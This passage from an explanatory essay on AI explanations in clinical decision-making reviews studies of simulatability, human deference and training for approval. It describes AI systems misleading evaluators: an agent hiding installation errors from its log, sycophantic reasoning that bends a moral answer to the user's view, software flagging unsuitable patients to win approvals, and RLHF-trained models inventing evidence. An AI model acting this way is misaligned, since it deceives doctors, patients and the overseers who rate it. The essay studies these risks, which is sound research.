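The strength of the simulator, the reader making the predictions, also matters. A strong simulator can often predict the effect of an edit from the conversation alone, so an explanation adds less. It is also better at working out what a detailed explanation implies, which makes its predictions worse when the details are wrong. The training did not cause the whole disagreement, since the untrained models' explanations had already failed to help in the August study.

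That study also did not find the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues report. A second model trained on the same data about the first predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. The tests differ, since Mayne and colleagues compared written explanations and that study compared yes-or-no predictions after training.

### Human readers

Almost all these readers were language models, which may use explanations differently from people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% of the time with them. On 700 questions, that is about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be due to chance. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point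 scale.

The explanations therefore made people much more confident in their predictions but not much more accurate. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. The researchers give the comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer.

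In the same study, language models appeared to gain far more from explanations, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. Their predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. A large gain for a language model is therefore weak evidence that a doctor would benefit as much.

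### Medical advice

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to free-text medical suggestions, using questions that people had sent to a Taiwanese health website. A reader can't predict the exact wording of a long answer, so the study measured precision as the share of expected suggestions that appeared in the new answer. GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 0.51 to 0.59 and a generality of 0.20 to 0.26. For news summaries, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 and generality was about 0.5.

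This result is a reason for caution about medical explanations, but the measurement is shaky. The annotators were students without medical training, and the automatic step that split explanations into separate points worked correctly for only 57% of the medical ones. The measure can also penalise good advice. In an example from Limpijankit and colleagues, a model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly and exercise less hard. If the person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might instead advise them to stop taking it. The new advice is sensible, but it would count against the first explanation because the expected suggestions are missing.

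A doctor could also ask the system directly what would have to be different for its prediction to change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, put this question to seven language models. In one task, the models predicted heart disease risk from a person's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, then proposed changes meant to reverse the prediction. The changes OpenAI's o3 proposed always worked, but on average they exceeded what was needed by half the largest possible distance between two patients. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, o3's proposals reversed the prediction only about 40% of the time. No model found the smallest change in more than 19% of the heart disease cases.

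Either kind of answer would sound precise in a consultation. With the first, a patient could be told that her blood pressure must fall to 110 when 130 would have been enough to change the prediction. With the second, she could be told that 134 is enough when it isn't.

Another way to test medical explanations is to remove the reasons they cite. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this with 150 medical exam questions and six language models. Removing a cited clinical concept from the question changed the model's answer only 23.3% of the time: 21% when the original answer was right and 40% when it was wrong.

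Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models take shortcuts and then justify their answers with plausible medical language. Their result does not show that three-quarters of the cited reasons were false, because they removed concepts one at a time, and removing one finding often leaves a good diagnosis unchanged. A patient with swollen legs, breathlessness and fluid on the lungs may still have heart failure if nobody mentions the legs. This could also explain why correct answers changed less often.

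### A predictable system can still be wrong

Even perfect simulatability does not ensure that a doctor can judge whether a recommendation is right. Suppose the software switches from drug B to drug A whenever kidney function falls below a certain level, and its explanation states that level exactly, so the doctor can predict every recommendation. If the level is too high, many patients who would do better on drug B will get drug A. A kidney specialist would notice the mistake from the explanation, but a trainee who didn't know the correct level could predict the software just as well and accept its advice.

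Hase and Potts make the same distinction about their training, which rewards a model for revealing what it relies on, whether or not that is good evidence. In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, the model agreed with her, and its reasoning didn't mention that her opinion had changed its answer. After training, the model still answered no, but it wrote in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate and that it would adjust its response to fit her view. The new reasoning is more useful only to a reader who knows that flattery is a poor reason for a moral judgment.

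Higher accuracy did not come with higher precision in the experiments by Chen and colleagues either. Averaged over both models, accuracy was 76% on the factual questions and precision was 80%. On the choice between responses, the models were right less often, 67% of the time, but precision was higher, at 89%.

None of these studies asked readers to accept or reject advice after making their predictions, so they can't show whether predicting a system better leads to better decisions. The earlier experiment on the fat content of meals gives a reason to doubt that it does, since people predicted the AI equally well with either kind of explanation but caught more of its errors with one.

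## If the system is usually right, does it matter why people agree?

A doctor who can't predict the software or catch its errors may still do best by agreeing with it if it is right more often than she is. Anything that made her agree more often would then usually make her right more often too, and whether she understood the reasons would hardly matter to her patients. Rejecting correct advice can also lead to deaths. In the brain-scan trial that Gaube and colleagues described, it did more harm than accepting wrong advice.

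Recent results make this argument harder to dismiss. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented a study, published in *Science* that October, of MAI-DxO, a system whose AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis as a panel of doctors would. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Much of the lead comes from the underlying language model. GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*).

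The physicians worked alone, though, and Microsoft did not test the specialists or teams who usually handle cases this hard. Simulated cases also can't show how patients would fare, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an earlier study in *Science* included cases from real emergency patients, and that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed the doctors. But performance depends heavily on the task. HealthDay (2026) describes a study in which language models were highly accurate on final diagnoses but worse at listing possible ones.

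Adding a human can make a good system worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Where the AI alone beat people alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so when the AI was better, they would on average have done better to accept all its answers. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

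### How accurate the system has to be

Suppose a purely persuasive explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong recommendations by the same amount, d. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, and let c be the harm of accepting a wrong one divided by the harm of refusing a right one. The explanation improves decisions when

p × d > c × (1 − p) × d

The d cancels, which leaves

p > c / (1 + c)

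If accepting a wrong drug does as much harm as refusing a right one, the system has to be right more than half the time. If it does four times the harm, the system has to be right more than 80% of the time, and at nineteen times the harm, more than 95%.

On hard diagnoses, persuasion can help at a much lower accuracy, because a doctor who refuses a wrong answer may only replace it with another wrong one. If she finds the right diagnosis a quarter of the time after refusing a wrong one, and all wrong diagnoses are equally bad, c is 0.25 and persuasion helps when the system is right in more than 20% of cases. At MAI-DxO's 83% accuracy, if acceptance rose by 10 percentage points, doctors would accept 8.3 more right diagnoses and 1.7 more wrong ones per 100 cases.

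But acceptance may not rise equally for right and wrong recommendations. In the earlier worked example, Explanation X raised it by 10 points for right recommendations and 40 points for wrong ones, so the system had to be right 80% of the time for the gains to match the losses. When people already accept nearly all the right advice, any further rise in acceptance has to come mostly from wrong advice. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which the AI was equally accurate on different tasks, but two of the tasks gave opposite results.

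| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If an explanation had persuaded everyone to accept every AI answer, accuracy would have risen from 69% to 73% on the reviews and fallen from 90% to 73% on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Whatever the reason, the case for deferring to the AI depends on how it performs alone compared with people *using* it, and Microsoft compared its system only with doctors working without it.

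### What the doctor knows about the patient

A doctor may have information that the system lacks. Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets months ago. The software has only a record of the prescription and her high readings, so it recommends a stronger drug and explains that her blood pressure has stayed high despite treatment. The explanation is reasonable given the record, and a doctor in the habit of agreeing might accept it despite what the patient said. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* reports this kind of effect, though its participants were judging candidates, not patients.

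This reply is weak when the doctor and the system have only the same scan to go on. It also gets weaker as systems become able to ask questions, since software like MAI-DxO could ask the woman whether she takes her tablets. And a doctor's extra information is sometimes only a hunch. The doctor is justified in overruling the system when she can say what it has missed and why that would change the answer.

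Some choices also depend on what the patient wants. Two men with the same symptoms might reasonably choose different antidepressants if one drives a lorry at dawn and can't risk drowsiness, while the other badly wants a night's sleep. Nobody can measure how often a system is right about such choices without knowing what each patient prefers. Microsoft's benchmark scored diagnoses, so its figures are of little help in deciding whether to defer to a system on treatment.

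Direct evidence on patients' values is scarce. The hotel and coffee experiment by Halimeh and colleagues raises some concern, because wording swayed people's choices among options that all matched their stated preferences. The problem is smaller if patients tell the software what matters to them and it describes the options accordingly. It hardly arises when almost everyone would want the same thing, such as antibiotics for bacterial meningitis.

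### When one system makes the same mistake everywhere

A widely used system can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that runs it, whereas doctors make different mistakes from one another. A doctor's judgment protects against the system's mistakes only if it doesn't simply follow the system's.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined both were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. Adding an AI model to a group of people improved accuracy, as did adding a person to a group of AI models. This is good evidence that human opinion can be valuable even when the AI is strong. But the study concerns combined diagnoses, and a doctor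 already persuaded by the software no longer contributes a separate one.

The doctor's independent judgment can help catch the software's errors, but resolving disagreements takes specialists' time. Suppose the software is right in 85% of cases, the doctor is right in 70%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are then wrong in 4.5 cases out of 100, so if a specialist settles every disagreement correctly, at most 4.5 errors remain, compared with 15 if the doctor accepts everything the software says. However, the specialist has to review at least 36 cases to prevent about 10 errors, and the software was already right in about 25 of them. Where specialists are scarce, a hospital might reasonably decide that this isn't worth it. The benefit also shrinks if the same cases are hard for both the doctor and the software, as they often will be.

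Developers can also learn from refusals where a system goes wrong. In the interview that Сизов reports, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes a "flywheel" in which a company puts a model into use, finds its gaps and fixes them. He expects this to begin in clinical decision support in 2027. A company that looked for those gaps in doctors' refusals would learn less if its explanations had won the doctors over. In the earlier example, explanation X cut refusals of wrong advice from 12 in 20 to 4 in 20, which would have hidden two-thirds of the errors that doctors had been reporting.

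Biopsies, later scans and regular audits can expose a system's faults even when doctors readily accept its advice, so a developer who has this information doesn't need refusals to find them. A repeated fault may then be easier to find than scattered human mistakes, and the developer can correct it everywhere at once. The loss of refusals is most worrying for treatment choices, which are harder to check afterwards.

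### Lower average error, more wrong calls

Average accuracy can improve while the decision that matters to patients gets worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI prediction on screen, example images that explained it, and marks on the cells the system had detected. They had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

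The AI helped on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a time limit. The experts also became more confident, and they gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own earlier estimate.

Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. For direct sequencing, the threshold is 25%. If a pathologist puts a sample above the threshold when it is really below, the test can miss a mutation and misdirect the patient's treatment. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a wrong judgment in 29 of these cases and overturned a right one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments made with AI. Overall, the switches left nine more assessments on the wrong side.

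Both results can be true at once. If a sample contains 70% tumour cells and the AI moves an expert's estimate from 50% to 62%, her error falls by 12 points, but the laboratory would have run the test anyway. If another sample contains 27% and the AI moves her estimate from 28% to 23%, her error grows by only 3 points, but the decision changes from right to wrong. A hospital that looked only at average error would see an improvement and miss reversals like the second.

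The 38 reversals may overstate the AI's influence. No comparison group repeated the task without AI, and an expert whose first estimate was 26% might have said 24% two weeks later anyway. The 7% doesn't show how often experts abandoned a correct estimate when the AI was wrong, because its denominator also includes cases where the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was wrong. The experiment also can't show whether the explanations contributed, since everyone who saw the AI's prediction saw the explanations too.

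There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth when time was short, off by an average of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. Experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less, which would protect them from its errors but also make them miss some of its good advice.

### Practice and skill

Doctors who defer to AI for long enough may lose the ability to judge without it. Budzyń et al. (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI before it came into routine use with 648 performed without it afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors found adenomas in about 145 of the 648 later patients, when at the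 earlier rate they would have found them in about 184.

If AI caused the whole drop, the loss of skill is serious, especially because the 19 doctors were highly experienced. But this was an observational study of one AI system at four Polish centres, as The Decoder notes, and other things may have changed over the same period. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They didn't compare different kinds of explanation, so the result doesn't show that doctors who agree for good reasons keep their skills better. Budzyń and colleagues also mention that working with AI might instead train clinicians.

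Losing a skill matters less if nobody will need it again. Few people regret that accountants no longer add long columns by hand. But doctors still need to find adenomas when the system is unavailable, and they need much the same skill to notice what it has missed. Deferring to the AI can erode that skill, so deference can look better over time partly because the doctors researchers compare with the AI have become less skilled.

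### Who answers for the decision

When a doctor signs off a recommendation, the patient can reasonably assume that she has judged it. If she accepted it because the explanation read well, nobody has judged it, despite her signature. Rosbach and colleagues cite unresolved questions of liability as one reason why AI systems don't yet decide alone in clinical practice, and why final responsibility stays with the doctor. As a result, the software can effectively decide while the doctor takes the blame.

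This is a moral and legal objection, so accuracy figures can't settle it, but it doesn't require a human judgment in every case. Doctors don't recount the cells after an automated blood count. The laboratory checks the machine and is responsible for its results. A hospital or manufacturer could accept responsibility for a diagnostic system in the same way and tell patients that software made the decision.

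That would be more honest than nominal review when the reviewer adds nothing. A hospital can find out whether reviewers help by comparing the system's decisions with the final decisions on the same cases, using an outcome that matters to patients. If the reviewers' changes do more harm than good, as they did with the fake hotel reviews, their signatures give a false impression of a safeguard. A laboratory could plausibly hand over tumour cell estimation completely once a system had beaten the experts who use it at the 25% threshold, provided the laboratory regularly checked a sample of the results against full cell counts. The system that Rosbach and colleagues tested wasn't ready for this, because it made substantial errors on about half the images. Choosing an antidepressant is a much poorer candidate, because the doctor has to learn what the patient wants and mistakes may never be discovered.

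Hospitals could also hand over only part of a decision to AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments, out of more than 100, in which researchers divided the subtasks between people and AI in advance. In those three, people and AI together did slightly better on average than the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval includes zero (−0.42 to 0.87).

Microsoft's planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston should allow a fairer comparison of MAI-DxO with doctors than simulated cases do. Patients who agree to take part will receive their usual care and also consult the system, and researchers will compare its advice with the doctors' independent assessments. Because doctors will still treat the patients, the study can't show what would happen if the system decided alone.

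## Why would a system rewarded for approval learn to persuade?

A developer can train a system to persuade without intending to. Suppose a company trains clinical software on doctors' responses, scoring each recommendation 1 if the doctor accepts it and 0 if she refuses. The software words its explanations in many ways, and training reinforces the wording that scores well. Accepting a wrong recommendation scores as much as accepting a right one, so training favors wording that makes doctors accept more of both. Wording that helps doctors catch errors lowers the score, unless it also persuades enough doctors to accept good advice they would have refused. RLHF has the same weakness, because raters can mark down only the errors they notice.

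The software could also raise its score by being right more often, but how much this helps depends on how well the doctors can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If it replaced 10 wrong recommendations in every 100 with right ones, doctors with perfect judgment would accept 10 more. The people who judged used-car prices from the AI's verdict alone were about 12 percentage points more likely to accept a right verdict than a wrong one, so they would have accepted only about 1.2 more (10 × 0.12). Wording that made them 2 percentage points more likely to accept any verdict would have added 2 acceptances per 100, more than the improvement in accuracy.

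The incentive to persuade is strongest when people check answers poorly and better answers are hard to produce. A system might need years of clinical trials to get better at choosing an antidepressant, but only more ratings to make its recommendation more convincing.

A system can learn to persuade without intending to deceive. Scott Emmons, who studies deception in RLHF, gives a childhood example in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. When his parents told him to clean the house and he wanted to go out and play, one strategy was to sweep the dirt under the couch. A child knows what he is doing, but Emmons deliberately defines deception without making any claim about what an AI system knows. Under his definition, a system deceives if it learns by trial and error to do things that give people a falsely good impression and earn a higher score. He expects the problem to grow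 as AI systems draw on thousands of cameras and far more computing power than their human evaluators have.

### Sixty approvals for thirty suitable patients

A doctor cannot protect herself just by remembering that the company trained the software to win her approval. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather and must honestly report whatever he finds. The judge knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction, but the prosecutor still gets more convictions than he would with an investigation that revealed everything.

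A treatment suits 30 of 100 patients, but the doctor can't tell which 30. She approves it for a patient if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it suits them. Without any explanation, she gives each patient a 30% chance, so she refuses all 100 and is right about 70. If the software identifies the suitable patients accurately, she approves those 30 and is right about all 100. But the software can double its approvals by flagging all 30 suitable patients and 30 of the 70 unsuitable ones. The doctor knows that half of the flagged patients are suitable, which just meets her standard, so she approves all 60.

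| What the software does | Approvals | Unsuitable patients treated | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no explanation | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Discloses everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Maximises approvals | 60 | 30 | 70 |

No rule can win more than 60 approvals from this doctor, because she approves only when at least half of the patients who look alike to her are suitable, and only 30 patients are suitable.

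The software's explanations don't have to be false. Suppose the treatment works only in patients with two genetic markers, and that 60 patients have the first marker, of whom 30 also have the second. An explanation that always reports the first marker and never mentions the second would produce exactly these 60 approvals. The doctor may know that the software leaves out the second marker. But if she can't test for it herself, she gains nothing by being stricter, because refusing every flagged patient would still leave her with 70 right decisions.

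The approval-maximising rule also gives the doctor some useful information, because none of the 40 patients it leaves unflagged is suitable. That information makes its flags credible. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare the rule to a car salesman who frankly tells some customers that a model isn't for them, which makes the others more willing to buy.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends the result to an AI system that advises a person on many yes-or-no questions at once and gains from every "yes". If the answers are independent, the system's best strategy leaves the person no more accurate than she would be without advice. If the answers are linked, she may learn something, because the system can't always shape her belief about one question without revealing something about another. But the advice can remove at most half of her errors, so a doctor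 who would be right 70% of the time by herself could reach at most 85%.

### What the doctor knows, fears and checks

The example assumes that the software follows a fixed rule and that the doctor knows it. A fixed rule is fairly realistic. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a developer commits to a rule by fixing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and releasing it. But few doctors could say what rule their software follows. A doctor who took every flag as proof would approve all 100 patients if the software flagged them all, and be right only 30 times. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) likewise distinguishes naive from sophisticated readers in its model of how people use highlighted information. A doctor who understands the rule can therefore expect at least 70 right decisions,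 but a more trusting doctor can do much worse.

The example also assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If treating an unsuitable patient does four times as much harm as refusing a suitable one, the doctor should approve only when the chance that the treatment suits the patient is at least 80%. The software can still flag 7 unsuitable patients along with the 30 suitable ones and win 37 approvals. The doctor's caution means the software can persuade her to treat far fewer unsuitable patients, but she is barely better off than if she had refused everyone. Treating the 7 unsuitable patients does 28 units of harm, while refusing all 30 suitable patients would do 30.

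If the software did not account for her caution and flagged 60 patients as before, each flagged patient would have only a 50% chance of being suitable, and she would approve none of them. A system that can predict what a particular reader will accept therefore has an advantage, though trial and error could lead to the same rule more slowly. Robertson similarly finds that a prosecutor can gain from persuasion even if the judge is extremely averse to convicting innocent people, but only if he does not underestimate her aversion.

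The doctor might also run her own test. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little more evidence would help their judge, because the prosecutor has left her exactly undecided between convicting and acquitting. Suppose the doctor's test exposes a third of the unsuitable patients and never rejects a suitable one. It catches 10 of the 30 unsuitable patients who were flagged, so her correct decisions rise from 70 to 80.

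But if the company keeps training the software on her responses, the software could adapt by flagging 45 unsuitable patients. Of these, 30 would pass her test, and she would be back to 60 approvals and 70 right decisions. In this example, a check has a lasting benefit only if it catches more than four in seven of the unsuitable patients, because the software then runs out of others to flag in place of those she catches.

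### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

People who rate AI systems during training often see only part of what a system has done. For example, a rater may read a finished paragraph about a patient without the records that the software searched to write it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a paper that Emmons co-wrote, work out what RLHF rewards in this situation. They distinguish the true value of what a system did from its believed value, which is the evaluator's estimate based on what she saw. Standard RLHF treats her as if she had seen everything, so it trains the system to maximise believed value. She can be wrong in two directions:

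- Overestimation error = believed value − true value, or zero if that is negative.
- Underestimation error = true value − believed value, or zero if that is negative.

Lang and colleagues compare the trained system's behaviour with the behaviour that has the highest true value. The trained system shows *deceptive inflation* if its behaviour looks better to the evaluator and she overestimates it more, on average, as when it sweeps dirt under the couch. It shows *overjustification* if she underestimates it less but its true performance is worse. Emmons gives the example of a child who keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents, who are watching television, can see he is cleaning. They get a more accurate picture of his work, but the cleaning takes longer and he gets in their way.

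Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour an evaluator believes is best is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The trained system looks at least as good as the best one but is worse, so the gap between its believed and true value must be larger than the best system's. On average, that gap equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so it can be larger only if the evaluator overestimates the trained system more (deceptive inflation) or underestimates it less (overjustification).

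In one example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, is installing software. After installing a graphics driver, it can stop or try to install a second program, which may fail. If it tries, it can let error messages appear in the log or suppress them. The evaluator sees only the log, so when the log contains nothing about the second program, she can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

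Lang and colleagues give stopping a value of 1, success 11 and a visible failure −4. They don't specify the chance of success or the extra penalty for hiding a failure. If the chance of success is 30% and the penalty is 5, a hidden failure is worth −9. The average value is then 1 for stopping, 0.5 for trying and leaving any failure visible, and −3 for trying and hiding any failure.

| The agent's choice | True value | Believed value if she suspects hiding at 20% | Believed value if she suspects hiding at 60% |
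|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Try, with errors shown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, with errors hidden | −3 | 2.6 | −0.2 |

The agent can stop, attempt the task and hide any errors, or attempt it and leave errors visible. Stopping is the best choice, and hiding errors is the worst. If the evaluator is trusting, training will favour hiding errors, which is called deceptive inflation. If she is suspicious, training will favour an attempt with visible errors, even though it isn't worth making, because a visible failure proves that the agent hid nothing. This is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues also simulated the example with an artificial evaluator, and the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

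Something similar could happen with explanations in medicine. A trusting rater might give a high score to a paragraph that recommends mirtazapine and omits the patient's earlier bad experience with it. A suspicious rater might reward a page of normal test results included to show that the software checked everything. A doctor with ten minutes per patient would then have to read that page.

This goes somewhat beyond the theorem, because Lang and colleagues leave out cases in which the AI system itself tells the evaluator how things went, as it does in an explanation. They also assume that she assigns a probability to every possible course of events and averages their values, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The theorem describes the behaviour with the highest believed value, but it doesn't show how close real training comes to it or how large the resulting errors are.

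### Why persuasion might not win

Improving accuracy can be an easier way to win approval than persuasion. If users quickly notice wrong answers, they approve correct ones far more often, so improving the answers raises approval substantially. Emmons also describes an incentive within RLHF that works against deception. When an evaluator underrates good work, the system gains approval by telling her what it did well.

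Even a system trained to persuade may rely mostly on true statements. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 81% of the AI systems' claims were rated accurate, although training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), rewarding models only for changing a reader's belief substantially amplified several misaligned strategies.

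Readers can also learn to discount what a system tells them. Lang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly, the value she believed the results had would, on average, equal their true value, so misleading her would bring no reward. Lang's evaluator judges how good the result is, whereas the doctor in the treatment example only says yes or no. This difference explains why the doctor can know the rule and still gain nothing from the flags.

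Suppose the company rewarded the software for the doctor's stated probability that the treatment suits each patient. Sixty patients at 50% add up to 30, and so do 30 patients at 100%, so the software would gain nothing by mixing unsuitable patients with suitable ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that persuasion brings no benefit when the reward rises in proportion to the reader's belief. Such a reward removes the incentive to blur the evidence, but full disclosure would bring no benefit either. The reward also works only if the doctor's probabilities are sound.

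To discount correctly, doctors need to find out how often the software was wrong, and with treatments they often can't. Raters have a further problem, Filan says in the interview, because they judge a system before its training is finished, and their beliefs may not fit the finished system. Their suspicion also affects how the system turns out. In Filan's example, a rater who thinks there is an 80% chance of deception will get a system that overjustifies, and one who puts the chance at 1% will get a system that deceives. A rater is right only if her level of suspicion produces a system that warrants it.

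Competition offers another defence. Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults several AI systems, each of which aims for good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Each prescription one company gains is lost by the others, so the biases cancel out when averaged. They prove that, under certain conditions, competition between such systems can leave the doctor as well off as if she had one system that fully shared her aims. The main condition is that some weighted mix of the systems' aims comes close to her own. This is plausible when companies compete over which drug she prescribes, but less so when the choice is between a drug and no drug, because all the companies would rather she prescribed something.

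Developers could also give evaluators better information, or at least allow for what they can't see. Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that does the latter. In four simulated cases where standard RLHF failed to find the best behaviour, the adjusted version found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. This version requires knowing what the evaluator believes after every possible observation, which nobody knows about a real person. Some information is also missing from the evaluator's ratings. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so her ratings can't show how much she minds the suppression.

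Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones from evaluators who have full information. For the treatment that suits 30 patients, full information would mean testing for the second marker and telling the doctor the result. She would then decide correctly for 100 patients instead of 70, but her approvals would fall from 60 to 30. A company that judged its software by approvals would therefore have little reason to pay for the test.

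## Has training for approval produced persuasion in practice?

A system with an incentive to persuade may not learn to do it. The most direct test is to have people judge the same model's answers before and after it is trained for approval, and count how many wrong answers they accept each time.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a specialised reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a general one built from chatbot users' preferences. They had too few human judgments of programs to build a reward model, so they rewarded programs that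 passed the two easiest tests, which was close to how their evaluators had checked programs in a pilot study.

They hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the answers, and 10 engineering and computing students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. Correct judgments earned them more money. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

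| | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Mistaken judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the model was right. If its accuracy had not changed at all, these figures would mean that, per 100 answers, people accepted about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones with the specialised reward model; 8 more wrong and 1 more right with the general one; and 14 more wrong and the same number of right ones in the programming task. Nearly all the extra approval therefore went to wrong answers, which is a worse effect than that of merely persuasive explanations. After training with the specialised reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of the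 answers, compared with the 50% they would have misjudged by tossing a coin.

The evaluators worked just as hard after the model was trained, but its errors had become harder to see. They used the full three minutes on questions from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs after training (558 seconds instead of 540). Before training, the model often backed a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence, or started by defending one option and finished by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which many faulty programs passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer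 layout made the mistake easy to find.

The researchers also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had with the reward for approval. Since the training method was the same, this suggests that the reward for approval caused the larger increase.

### A reward model that never saw the story

The question-answering result has a serious problem. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the study's reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument. Without the passage, they could judge how an argument sounded but could not check whether it was true.

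The model in training also lacked information, because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while the average passage had about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. A model that sees so little of the passage can seldom learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by arguing better. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

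They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out how much of this was due to the missing text, they kept the new model but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story was essential to the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original decline also depended on the older model or the way the researchers had prompted it. (A reward that rises while accuracy stands still would be bad enough, since the arguments would please the reward model more without being any truer.)

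Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the original study's human evaluation, and they retrained only the question-answering model that used the general reward model. They expect the specialised reward model to have the same fault, because it was not given the passage either. For the programming task, they found that the original code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain why the programs became harder to read, but they did not test this.

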